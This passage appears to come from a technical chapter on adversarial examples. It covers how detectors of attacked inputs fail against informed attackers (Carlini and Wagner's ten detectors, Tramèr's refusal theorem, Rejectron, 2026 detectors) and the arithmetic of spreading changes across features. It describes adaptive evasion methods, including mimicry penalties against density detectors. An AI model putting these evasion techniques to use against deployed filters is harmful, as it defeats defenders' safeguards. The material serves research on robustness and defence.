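where the $x_i$ are the $n$ training examples of class $t$. The function $\phi$ turns an input into the features that the detector compares, often the outputs of a network's last hidden layer. A training example identical to $x$ adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of $\sigma$ adds 0.37, and one at $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001. The detector refuses to label $x$ if $s(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more ordinary inputs.

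In the earlier email example, a spammer at (8, 1) who faces no detector has to move about 5 to reach the line where office words equal sales words. If the filter rejects everything outside the two discs of familiar mail, he has to reach the legitimate disc, which is about 7.9 away. The detector therefore makes him move about 60% further, but he finishes inside the trusted region, where a familiarity score can't flag him.

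### Aiming for the dense part of the wrong class

The attack by Biggio and colleagues already includes the term this spammer needs, an average of the same form as $s(x)$ that pulls an input towards known legitimate samples.

Biggio and colleagues added this density term for a different reason. An attack that only tries to lower the classifier's score can get stuck in an empty region where the score has stopped falling but the label is still "malicious". The term makes this less likely by pulling the input towards legitimate samples. They call it the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic.

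Mimicry can make an attacker move further, as it did for the handwritten 3. An attacker facing a density-based detector has to accept this extra distance, and the question is how large it is.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured this for ten detectors from seven papers, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tested each detector against an attacker who didn't know it was there. If that attacker failed, they tested it against one who knew everything about it. For some detectors, they also tried an attacker who knew only the method and had to train their own copy of the detector.

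Their attack searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x').$$

The first term keeps the image close to its starting point $x$. The second stays positive until the classifier gives $x'$ the attacker's chosen wrong label, and $c$ balances the two terms. An informed attacker adds the detector to the second term, so that $x'$ has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

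Two of the detectors were neural networks trained on examples of attacks. One was the classifier itself with an extra class called "adversarial", and the other was a separate network. On MNIST, they caught 98.5% and 98% of attacks, respectively, when the attacker didn't know about them. The informed attacker evaded both every time, and had to move the image only 10% to 13% further than without a detector. The table shows the informed attacker's average L2 change, which was 2.05 on MNIST without a detector.

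| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 | Rises by less than 5% |
| Separate network that sees the image | 2.31 | Rises by less than 5% |
| Separate network that sees the classifier's inner layers | Not reported | Rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Kernel density estimation | 3.81 | Fails even against the unaware attacker |
| Disagreement among randomised copies of the classifier | 3.68 | Rises about fivefold, to 1.1 |

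If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 2.05 on MNIST averages about 19 gray levels out of 255 per pixel, and 3.81 averages about 35. People can begin to notice a change of that size. On CIFAR-10, even the change of 1.1 averages only about 5 levels, and Carlini and Wagner call it imperceptible.

To beat kernel density estimation on MNIST, they added the penalty

$$\max\{-\log s(x') - m,\; 0\},$$

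where $m$ is the median of $-\log s$ over the training images. The penalty disappears once the altered image looks more familiar than half of the training data. This is Biggio and colleagues' mimicry with a stopping point. The attacker didn't need the defender's data for it. When he had only 5% of the training set and the defender had the other 95%, the attack still worked with the same amount of change.

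On CIFAR-10, the attacker didn't need the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared adversarial examples from their ordinary attack, which ignores the detector, with the original images. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had the higher familiarity score. The detector compares an image with the class the classifier assigns to it, so these adversarial examples looked more typical of the wrong class than the originals did of the right one.

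This is compatible with the finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial images leave the data manifold at nearly a right angle, because they measured distance between images, while this detector measures distance between hidden-layer features. An image can be unusual and still produce typical features. The trusted region therefore depends on how the defender represents the input, and an attacker who can manipulate the features can reach the middle of that region by changing the image only slightly. In the email example, the attacker had to travel to the legitimate disc to get inside it, but deep features can break this link between how far he moves and how close he gets to trusted inputs.

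Detectors that look at the pixels directly had a different weakness. One used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which images vary most and least. Adversarial digits varied much more than natural digits along the directions of least variation. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of MNIST images, which is nearly always black but which attacks had made slightly gray. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. On MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can leave the border unchanged.

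The most effective detector ran the network many times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and rejected inputs on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it left 60% of adversarial examples detected, which made the detector look far stronger than it was. When they changed the attack so that the image had to fool many of the randomised networks at once, it succeeded 98% of the time.

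Several detectors would also have been hard to use in practice. On CIFAR-10, the detector that examined the classifier's inner layers caught 81% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it, but it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. If a service received 10,000 ordinary images and 100 such attacks, the detector would stop 81 attacks and reject 2,800 ordinary images.

### Refusal can double the distance

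The experiments don't show whether a better detector could force attackers to move much further, but a simple example gives part of the answer. Suppose all inputs of one class are at 0 on a number line and all inputs of the other are at 10. A classifier that must label everything has to switch labels somewhere in between, so an attacker starting from at least one of the classes can get a wrong label by moving 5 or less. A classifier that can refuse inputs may label only 0 and 10 and refuse everything in between, so the attacker has to move the full 10 to get a wrong label.

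Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this trade-off between refusal and distance holds in general. A detector is robust on an input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or refuses. Refusing $x$ itself counts as an error, since otherwise a detector that refused everything would count as robust.

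The first half of the result turns any such detector into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given an input $z$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $z$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search for any input $z'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ that the detector does label, and use the label of $z'$.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

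Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $z$. If the detector labels $z$, the label is correct because $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it refuses, the search can't come up empty, because $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and the detector labels it. The search may find a different input $z'$, but by the triangle inequality,

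$$d(x,z') \le d(x,z) + d(z,z') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector gives no wrong labels within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $z'$ is correct too. The new classifier is therefore robust at $\varepsilon/2$ on every input where the detector was robust at $\varepsilon$.

For the converse, suppose we have a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. We build a detector that rejects an input $z$ if the classifier gives any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ a different label from $z$, and otherwise keeps the classifier's label. If the classifier is robust on $x$, it labels every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ correctly, so the detector accepts $x$ and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to $z$, the midpoint between $x$ and $z$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint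 correctly. If the detector accepts $z$, then $z$ has the same label as the midpoint, so that label is correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. The receiver can detect errors as long as they don't turn one valid message into another, but to correct them it must know which valid message is nearest.

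The first half holds for any metric. The second needs a midpoint, which exists for L1, L2 and L-infinity changes but not always for edits counted in whole numbers. For example, if two messages differ in three words, no message is within 1.5 words of both. Neither half covers stickers placed on an image if only the sticker's size is limited. Two small stickers in opposite corners don't combine into one small sticker, so the triangle inequality fails.

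A defender who relies on attackers' costs can use the theorem to work out how much refusing inputs can add to deterrence. Suppose each unit of distance costs the attacker $p$. A classifier that is robust at distance $r$ deters attackers whose gain is less than $pr$, and the detector built from it deters those whose gain is less than $2pr$. Doubling the threshold could be enough if most attackers are close to breaking even, but it makes little difference against someone who stands to gain ten times his costs.

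The detector built in the second half also rejects some unaltered inputs. It accepts an unaltered input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything nearby, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs equals the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers that are 82% to 94% accurate on unaltered images, and 27% to 64% accurate when an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. Detectors built from these classifiers would withstand changes of up to 16/255 on 27% to 64% of images, but would correctly label only the same share of unaltered images.

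The fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 in Carlini and Wagner's experiment is consistent with this, because it is relative to an undefended network that was extremely easy to attack, while Tramèr compares a detector with the classifier that someone could build from it.

### Claims that were too good

Tramèr used the first half of the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. If a detector's claimed accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$ is much higher than the best known classifier's accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$, either its inventors have unknowingly found a far more robust classifier, or the claim is wrong. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. The table shows five of the claims. The last column uses classifiers published between 2019 and 2021.

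| Images | Year of detector | Limit on change, $\varepsilon$ | Claimed accuracy with refusal at $\varepsilon$ | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2018 | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | L-infinity, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | L2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | L-infinity, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | L2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |

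Tramèr often had to work out the claimed accuracy from other figures. The 2021 detector rejected up to 20% of ordinary images and missed up to 19% of attacks, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of ordinary images. Even if these errors never overlap, the accuracy is at least 56%. Because this is a lower bound, the actual claims may have been stronger than the table suggests.

No detector could satisfy the MNIST claim made for the same 2021 detector. The claim allowed L2 changes of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace many of the images with genuine images of a different digit. The inventors had tried adaptive attacks, but these can't have been close to the strongest possible. Most of the other detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

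Classifiers have improved since then. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, treats 70.69% as the state-of-the-art robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Tramèr's theorem lets us compare this figure with a detector's accuracy at 16/255. The 2018 detector in the table would imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The classifier from *Auto-ART* would score at most 70.69% at that limit, because robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit increases. The 2018 result would therefore still be a breakthrough, even if the record is now a few points higher.

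The check can only rule out bad claims. The detector with 66% in the table passes because its claim is modest, but a better attack might still defeat it.

### Whether computation matters

The classifier in Tramèr's first construction has to search for a nearby input that the detector accepts. This search is generally intractable for a neural network, so the construction does not give a practical classifier. An efficient detector could therefore exist for a task that has no efficient robust classifier.

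Tramèr thinks this possibility gives little reason to believe the published claims. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and he argues that robust classifiers are currently limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but still do much worse on new ones. Researchers have proved for one artificial task, with two bell-shaped classes, that robustness requires more data however much computation is available. Tramèr says he doesn't know whether extra computation could help on natural images.

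Certified defences offer some support for the factor of two. These defences come with a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given input, so an overlooked attack can't inflate their measured accuracy. The best certified classifier he considers was 39% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best certified detector was 37% accurate at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector was efficient, so it gained almost all the extra distance the theorem allows.

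Computation clearly matters on some cryptographic tasks. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct one from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each ordinary input contains a public key, an unencrypted bit and an encrypted copy of that bit, which is also the correct label. A classifier can learn to read the unencrypted bit and be right every time. The attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one, while the correct label remains the encrypted bit. The classifier is then wrong half the time, and no efficient detector can notice the change, because finding the mismatch would require breaking the encryption. A defender with unlimited computing power could decrypt the bit and label every input correctly.

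In this example, the attacker changes at most one bit and the result is indistinguishable from trusted data, so a familiarity score can't help the defender detect the attack. Real images contain no such lock, as far as anyone knows. The example shows only that density-based detection can fail completely for some tasks that are easy to learn.

Gluch and colleagues also prove a more general result about classification with arbitrary inputs. For any learnable task, either an attacker with roughly the square of the defender's computing resources can fool every weaker defender with inputs that look natural, or a defender with the same advantage can withstand every weaker attacker, or both. The result doesn't establish which holds for a given task.

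An early version of the same work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), compares detecting an attack with answering correctly despite it. It reports that the two are equivalent for classification even when both sides have limited resources, a result similar to Tramèr's theorem. It also reports that they are not equivalent for generative tasks, where many answers can be correct. The later version constructs a generative task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input provably does better than any model fixed in advance.

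That is relevant to Tramèr's doubt, because his constructed classifier also does its extra work after seeing the input. But the proof relies on a task designed for the purpose, and the evidence from practical defences is weaker. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra computation on each input. None of those tested improved on fixed classifiers against adaptive attacks, and all of them increased the computation needed to run the classifier.

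### A guarantee against arbitrary inputs

Tramèr's detector judges one input at a time, using rules fixed in advance, and his theorem assumes a limit on how far the attacker can move. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any input, but the learner receives all the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse.

The game has three stages. First the learner trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. An attacker who knows $h$, the training data, the correct rule and the learner's method then replaces as many of $n$ ordinary test inputs as he likes. Finally the learner examines the test inputs and chooses its refusals, using an algorithm called Rejectron:

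1. Search the family of permitted classifiers for one that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs that are still accepted.
2. If there is one, refuse every input on which the two classifiers disagree, and search again.
3. If there isn't, stop and use $h$ to label the remaining inputs.

Each round refuses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so the algorithm stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

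For example, suppose files are harmless if their measured value lies in some unknown interval. The training data contain harmless files at 4, 5 and 6 and malicious ones at 1 and 9. The learner's classifier accepts everything from 4 to 8, but the correct upper limit is 6.5. An attacker discovers this and fills the test set with copies of a malicious file at 7.5. A rule that accepts only 4 to 6 fits the training data equally well but rejects all of these copies. Because of this disagreement, the algorithm refuses to classify any file above 6 and up to 8. It might have accepted a single file at 7.5, because one disagreement wouldn't exceed the share $\varepsilon$.

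This also shows why the learner needs access to the test inputs. Without them, it has to decide in advance which inputs to refuse, and an attacker who finds one input that it accepts and misclassifies can submit copies of it indefinitely. With them, it can detect that a thousand copies together are suspicious, even though each copy looks no more suspicious than an ordinary input.

Few errors remain among the accepted test inputs if the correct rule belongs to the family and $h$ makes no errors on the training examples. The correct rule then agrees with $h$ on all of those examples. If $h$ mislabelled more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the accepted test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with $h$ on those inputs, so the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm also never rejects a training example. Ordinary new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so with enough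 data it seldom rejects them either.

More precisely, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs that the classifier mislabels and the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses are each at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here $d$ is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. Intervals on a line have $d = 2$, because they can label any two points in all four ways but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for intervals is about 7.6% when $n = 10{,}000$ and 0.9% when $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

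Neither of the two distances appears in the guarantee. It holds wherever the attacker starts, which answers the objection by Gilmer and colleagues that real attackers choose their own starting points. It also limits sabotage, because the attacker can't make the learner refuse more than a small share of the inputs he left alone. It rightly sets no limit on how many of the attacker's own inputs the learner refuses. In a related result, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al., 2025) shows that every task of bounded VC dimension has a defence against all attackers.

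The guarantee is weaker than it looks for an attacker who needs only a few successes. With a million test inputs and a bound of 0.9%, about 9,000 mislabelled inputs are consistent with it. A spammer who sends 5,000 messages might get every one of them through. (Whether he can hide by spreading his attacks across batches is a separate problem.)

The amount of data needed is a more serious obstacle for modern classifiers. For a family with a VC dimension of a million, bringing $\varepsilon^*$ down to 10% would take nearly 7 billion training examples and as many test inputs. In the worst case, a better algorithm couldn't reduce these numbers much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some tasks the combined rate of errors and refusals has to be of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as much data. In ordinary learning, where nobody tampers with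 the test inputs, the same reduction in errors takes roughly ten times as much.

The result also depends on the assumption that some classifier in the family is perfect. If the best one makes errors at a rate $\eta$, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. An unavoidable error rate of 1% could therefore mean a combined rate of around 10%, depending on the constant. The learner also has to wait for a batch of test inputs, so it would suit a site that reviews uploaded images once a day better than a self-driving car, which has to react immediately.

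In a small test, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters. They filled one test set with copies of letters the classifier got wrong and mixed capitals into another. They used the simplest version of a related algorithm, which doesn't use the training labels. Most of the letters it rejected were adversarial or capitals, and it was highly accurate on the letters it accepted. They present this as a proof of concept.

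### Detectors from 2026

New detectors are still based on the idea that attacks leave a recognisable trace. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) describes a way to detect the fine-grained noise that common L-infinity attacks add to an image. The detector divides the energy in the differences between neighbouring pixels by the total energy of the image. This ratio is low for natural images because they are mostly smooth apart from their edges. On a photograph of peppers, a one-step attack raised the ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its normal value, and a stronger attack with many small steps raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times.

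Corbino tested only that photograph and didn't try an adaptive attack. He concedes that an attacker who included the ratio in the search could bring it close to normal, though he expects that this would make the attack less successful or require a larger change. The comparison between the two attacks also suggests that such evasion is possible, because the stronger one left less of a trace. A smooth wave with the same maximum change per pixel moved the ratio by only 1%, so displacement alone doesn't trigger the detector, and an attacker who could fool the classifier with smooth changes would go undetected.

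The Mahalanobis detector that Borji tested failed completely once the attack took it into account, but Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) report a better outcome in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*. They studied robots whose software predicts a short stretch of future video and uses it to choose an action. Their attacker alters the camera image slightly to corrupt this prediction. The defence is the same in principle, although the system isn't a classifier. It measures how much the model's own noise-removal step would change the predicted frames, and flags predictions that would need a large correction.

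The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attacked prediction as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Against an attacker who ignored the detector, the AUC was 0.89 at the smallest of three budgets and 1.00 at the other two. In a further test, the attacker also minimised suspicion, with a weight $\lambda$. Corruption in the table is 0 if the attacked prediction points in the same direction as the clean one, and grows as they diverge.

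| Weight on avoiding detection, $\lambda$ | Corruption | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence holds, because an attacker can evade it only by giving up the corruption. But in their own figures, evasion seems to reduce the corruption without eliminating it. At $\lambda = 2$ the attacker keeps 56% of the corruption, and the detector rates the attacked predictions as less suspicious than clean ones. At some point between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, the detector does no better than guessing, and the attacker probably keeps between 56% and 86% of the corruption.

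It is unclear how much damage the remaining corruption would do. A corruption of 0.156 exceeds the 0.1 threshold at which one of the paper's checks counts a prediction as unreliable, but that check measures corruption directly. A separate check, which identified the robot's task from the predicted video, was wrong in only 12% of cases under an attack that ignored the detector. The adaptive test also covered only four tasks.

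Another of their experiments fits the original hope better. The attacker tried to turn the prediction into a particular familiar scene rather than just corrupt it. When the target was the same scene with a different instruction, whose prediction was already 89% similar, he closed about half the remaining gap and fooled a check in all five cases. When the target was a different scene, he closed only a fifth of the gap, the predicted video still showed the original scene, and he fooled the check in none of eight cases. Reaching a chosen part of the trusted region was much harder than leaving it, at least when that part was far away. In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, the attacker chose the wrong label in advance and reached the dense part of that class with a change nobody could see.

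## When do many small feature changes beat one large change?

Carlini and Wagner's changes to CIFAR-10 photographs were invisible partly because the attack spread them over thousands of pixel values. Spreading a change can be much easier for an attacker than making one large change, or much harder. It depends on how the difficulty of changing a feature grows with the size of the change.

### The shape of the price

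Suppose a classifier adds up 100 features, each with a weight of 1, and the attacker has to lower the total by 10. He can lower one feature by 10 or all 100 features by 0.1. The table shows his total penalty under four rules, where $z$ is the size of the change to a single feature.

| Price of changing one feature by $z$ | One change of 10 | 100 changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 10 | 10 |
| $z^2$ | 100 | 1 |
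| $\sqrt{z}$ | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| $z^2 + 0.25$ | 100.25 | 26 |

Under the squared penalty, the first 0.1 of change to a feature adds 0.01, while the last 0.1 on the way to 10 adds 1.99, so the attacker keeps the total lower by spreading small changes across as many features as possible. Under the square-root penalty, the first 0.1 adds 0.32 and the last adds 0.016, so the attacker should keep changing the same feature. Under the linear penalty, the split makes no difference.

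The last rule adds a fixed fee of 0.25 for each feature the attacker touches, and neither column shows his best attack. If he spreads the change evenly over $k$ features, he pays

$$\frac{100}{k} + 0.25k,$$

which is lowest at $k = 20$. He then changes 20 features by 0.5 each and pays 10. The small fee has raised the cost of the best attack from 1 to 10. To get the same increase without a fee, the defender would have to multiply the squared price of every feature by ten.

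A fixed penalty for each changed feature also limits how much the attacker gains from having more features to choose from. Under the squared penalty alone, another 100 features of the same kind would halve the attacker's total penalty from 1 to 0.5. With the fixed penalty added, the total would stay at 10, because the attacker would still change only 20 features.

If a defender makes large changes to a feature disproportionately harder than small ones, the attacker has a reason to spread his changes across many features, whereas a fixed amount of effort for each feature changed gives him a reason to change fewer. Whether the defender can impose that fixed effort depends on the setting. A fraudster may have to forge a separate document for every fact he alters, however slightly, but software can alter every pixel in an image as easily as one.

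An alarm on each feature is an extreme case of a penalty that gets steeper as a change grows, because changes below the threshold carry no penalty. If each alarm goes off only for changes above 0.1, the attacker in this example can remove all 10 points without setting one off. Halving the threshold to 0.05 still lets him remove 5.

### The general rule

For linear scores, one formula covers all the usual norms. Let $w$ be the list of weights, $\delta$ the list of changes and $g$ the number of points the attacker has to remove. Suppose his cost is the norm

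$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which gives L1 at $p = 1$, L2 at $p = 2$ and L-infinity in the limit as $p$ grows. Then

$$\text{minimal evasion cost} = \frac{g}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. By Hölder's inequality, a change of size $\|\delta\|_p$ can move the score by at most $\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$. The attacker therefore needs a change of size at least $g/\|w\|_q$, and some change always achieves this minimum. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove a version of this result for an attacker who can alter only some of the features.

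| Attacker's cost | Dual norm of the weights | Cheapest attack | Cost with 100 weights of 1 | Cost after one weight rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest weight | Change only a feature with the largest weight | 10 | 1 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squares | Change features in proportion to their weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| L-infinity | Sum of weights | Change every feature equally | 0.1 | 0.092 |

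The L1 row shows Lowd and Meek's single-feature result. When one weight rises to 10, the L1 attacker's cost falls by 90%, but the L-infinity attacker's cost falls by only 8%. A defender who expects L1 attacks should therefore avoid relying heavily on any one feature. The L-infinity attacker's cost depends on the sum of the weights, so against that attacker it may be better to rely on a few strong features than on many weak ones.

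The best attack gradually becomes less concentrated as $p$ rises from 1 (L1) to 2 (L2). The change to each feature is proportional to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, so a feature with twice the weight of another gets 1,024 times the change at $p = 1.1$, four times at $p = 1.5$ and twice at $p = 2$. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested this range on nine image networks in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted attacks that concentrate on few pixels but also vary smoothly across the image, because both properties may help hide a change. Values of $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise.

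### Why invisible changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the same arithmetic explains adversarial examples. An ordinary digital image can't record changes smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to them. But suppose a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and the attacker changes every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that helps him. The score then moves by

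$$\varepsilon m n.$$

No feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total effect of the changes grows with the number of features, $n$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size $m$, random changes typically move the score by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the planned change is about 55 times as effective as a random one.

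Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method measures how the training loss, a score of how wrong the network is, responds to each pixel. It then changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of them after the attack. A change of 0.25 is visible, though people can still read the digits. On a larger photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, too small to see, fooled a network.

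Training on these attacks reduced the digit network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% to 90%, as expected from the cancellation argument.

### Whether more pixels mean more vulnerability

If $\varepsilon$ and $m$ stay fixed, doubling the number of pixels should double the effect of an attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that $m$ doesn't stay fixed. Developers set a network's initial weights smaller when each unit has more inputs, so that its output keeps the same scale. With $d$ inputs, a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the attack's effect is therefore about

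$$\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

Going from a 32-by-32 image to a 224-by-224 image multiplies the number of values by 49, which makes the attack about 7 times as effective, the square root of 49. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this square-root scaling for a wide class of ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of their design.

The growth depends on holding the largest allowed change per pixel constant. The theorem also implies that if the attacker has a fixed L2 limit on the change to the whole image, extra pixels don't help him. If he has a fixed L1 limit, the larger image makes his attack about 7 times less effective.

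To see whether training removes the effect, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels wide by copying pixels, then trained networks on each size. The larger images contained no new information and the networks were no more accurate on them, but vulnerability still grew roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. Adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually eliminated it, although by then accuracy on unaltered images had begun to fall. Shafahi and colleagues similarly found that enlarging images of digits made only classifiers with ordinary training easier to fool. Extra pixels help an attacker who spreads changes across the image only if training leaves the network sensitive to too many of them.

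### Testing the linear account

Under the linear account, an attacker who can change only 25 of the 100 equal features has to move each by 0.4 instead of 0.1. The total change becomes four times as large in L-infinity norm and twice as large in L2 norm, while its L1 norm stays at 10.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this prediction on 10,000 photographs by letting an attack change only a random subset of pixel values. Under L-infinity, the success rate depended almost entirely on the budget multiplied by the share of values the attack could change. Under L2, it depended on the budget multiplied by the square root of that share. Both results match the linear formula. L1 attacks matched it less well, probably because they depend on the few most sensitive values, which a random subset may leave out.

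Locking features gives a defender fairly modest protection. If the defender locks 90% of an image's values, an L-infinity attacker has to change the other 10% about ten times as much, for example by 10 gray levels instead of 1. An attacker who can choose which 10% to change would need smaller changes.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear account. In the ReLU networks it tested, the line between an image and its altered version crossed many linear regions, usually more than a line in a random direction. If local linearity strictly explained adversarial examples, both images should lie in the same region. On average, the slopes along the line differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250%. In networks trained to resist attacks, lines crossed up to five times fewer regions, so these networks were more linear than ordinary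 ones.

These results may be compatible. For small changes to add up, the score has to keep moving in roughly the right direction, but it doesn't have to follow a straight line. A perfectly linear function can still be hard to attack if its slope is shallow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the slope predicted vulnerability very closely across several training methods, which suggests that the problem is steepness rather than linearity. Their attacks were small, so the slope at the starting image may be a worse guide to larger attacks.

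### Can a joint test catch what single tests miss?

A defender might try to catch a spread-out attack by testing all the features together. Suppose he monitors 10,000 independent features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker shifts every one by 0.04. No test of a single feature will reliably detect the shift, because the feature's standard deviation is 25 times as large.

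An obvious joint test is to add up the squares of all the features. For ordinary inputs, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 141. The attack raises the average by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.04^2 = 16,$$

or about 0.11 standard deviations. If the defender sets the alarm to go off for 5% of ordinary inputs, it will go off for about 6% of attacked ones. Geometrically, an ordinary input is about 100 from the centre of the data, and the attack moves it 4 at nearly a right angle, which leaves it about 100.08 from the centre.

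A test along the attack direction does much better. Suppose the defender knows whether the attacker will raise or lower each feature. He gives each feature a matching sign, adds them all up and divides by 100. The result has a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary inputs, and the attack shifts it by

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.04}{100} = 4.$$

With the same 5% rate of false alarms, he now catches about 99% of attacks.

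But he has to know the direction before he sees the input. If he gets 60% of the signs right, the shift falls from 4 standard deviations to 0.8, and if he guesses at random, it is usually close to zero. Choosing the signs that make the input look most suspicious doesn't solve this, because with 10,000 features, almost every ordinary input has some combination of signs that puts it about 80 standard deviations from the average.

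An L2 change of 4 could go unnoticed even if the attacker put all of it into one feature, because nearly half of ordinary inputs have at least one feature beyond 4. At an L2 size of 8, a single large change would stand out clearly, but the same change spread over many features would raise the sum of squares by only 64, less than half a standard deviation.

A defender can guess the direction by assuming that the attacker follows the classifier's weights. For a linear classifier, the directional test is then much the same as the classifier's own score. That score can show that the input has moved, but only towards values that may be normal for the other class. If the classes differ only by small shifts in many features, the attacker can match all of those shifts, and no test can then distinguish the input from a genuine member of the other class.

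Correlations between features can help the defender detect small changes. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 changes the difference between them by more than 4 of its standard deviations, while raising both by 0.3 changes their sum by only 0.3 of its standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations automatically, so it can catch small changes that break them. An attacker who knows the correlations can try to preserve them, as Borji's adaptive attack on a Mahalanobis detector did.

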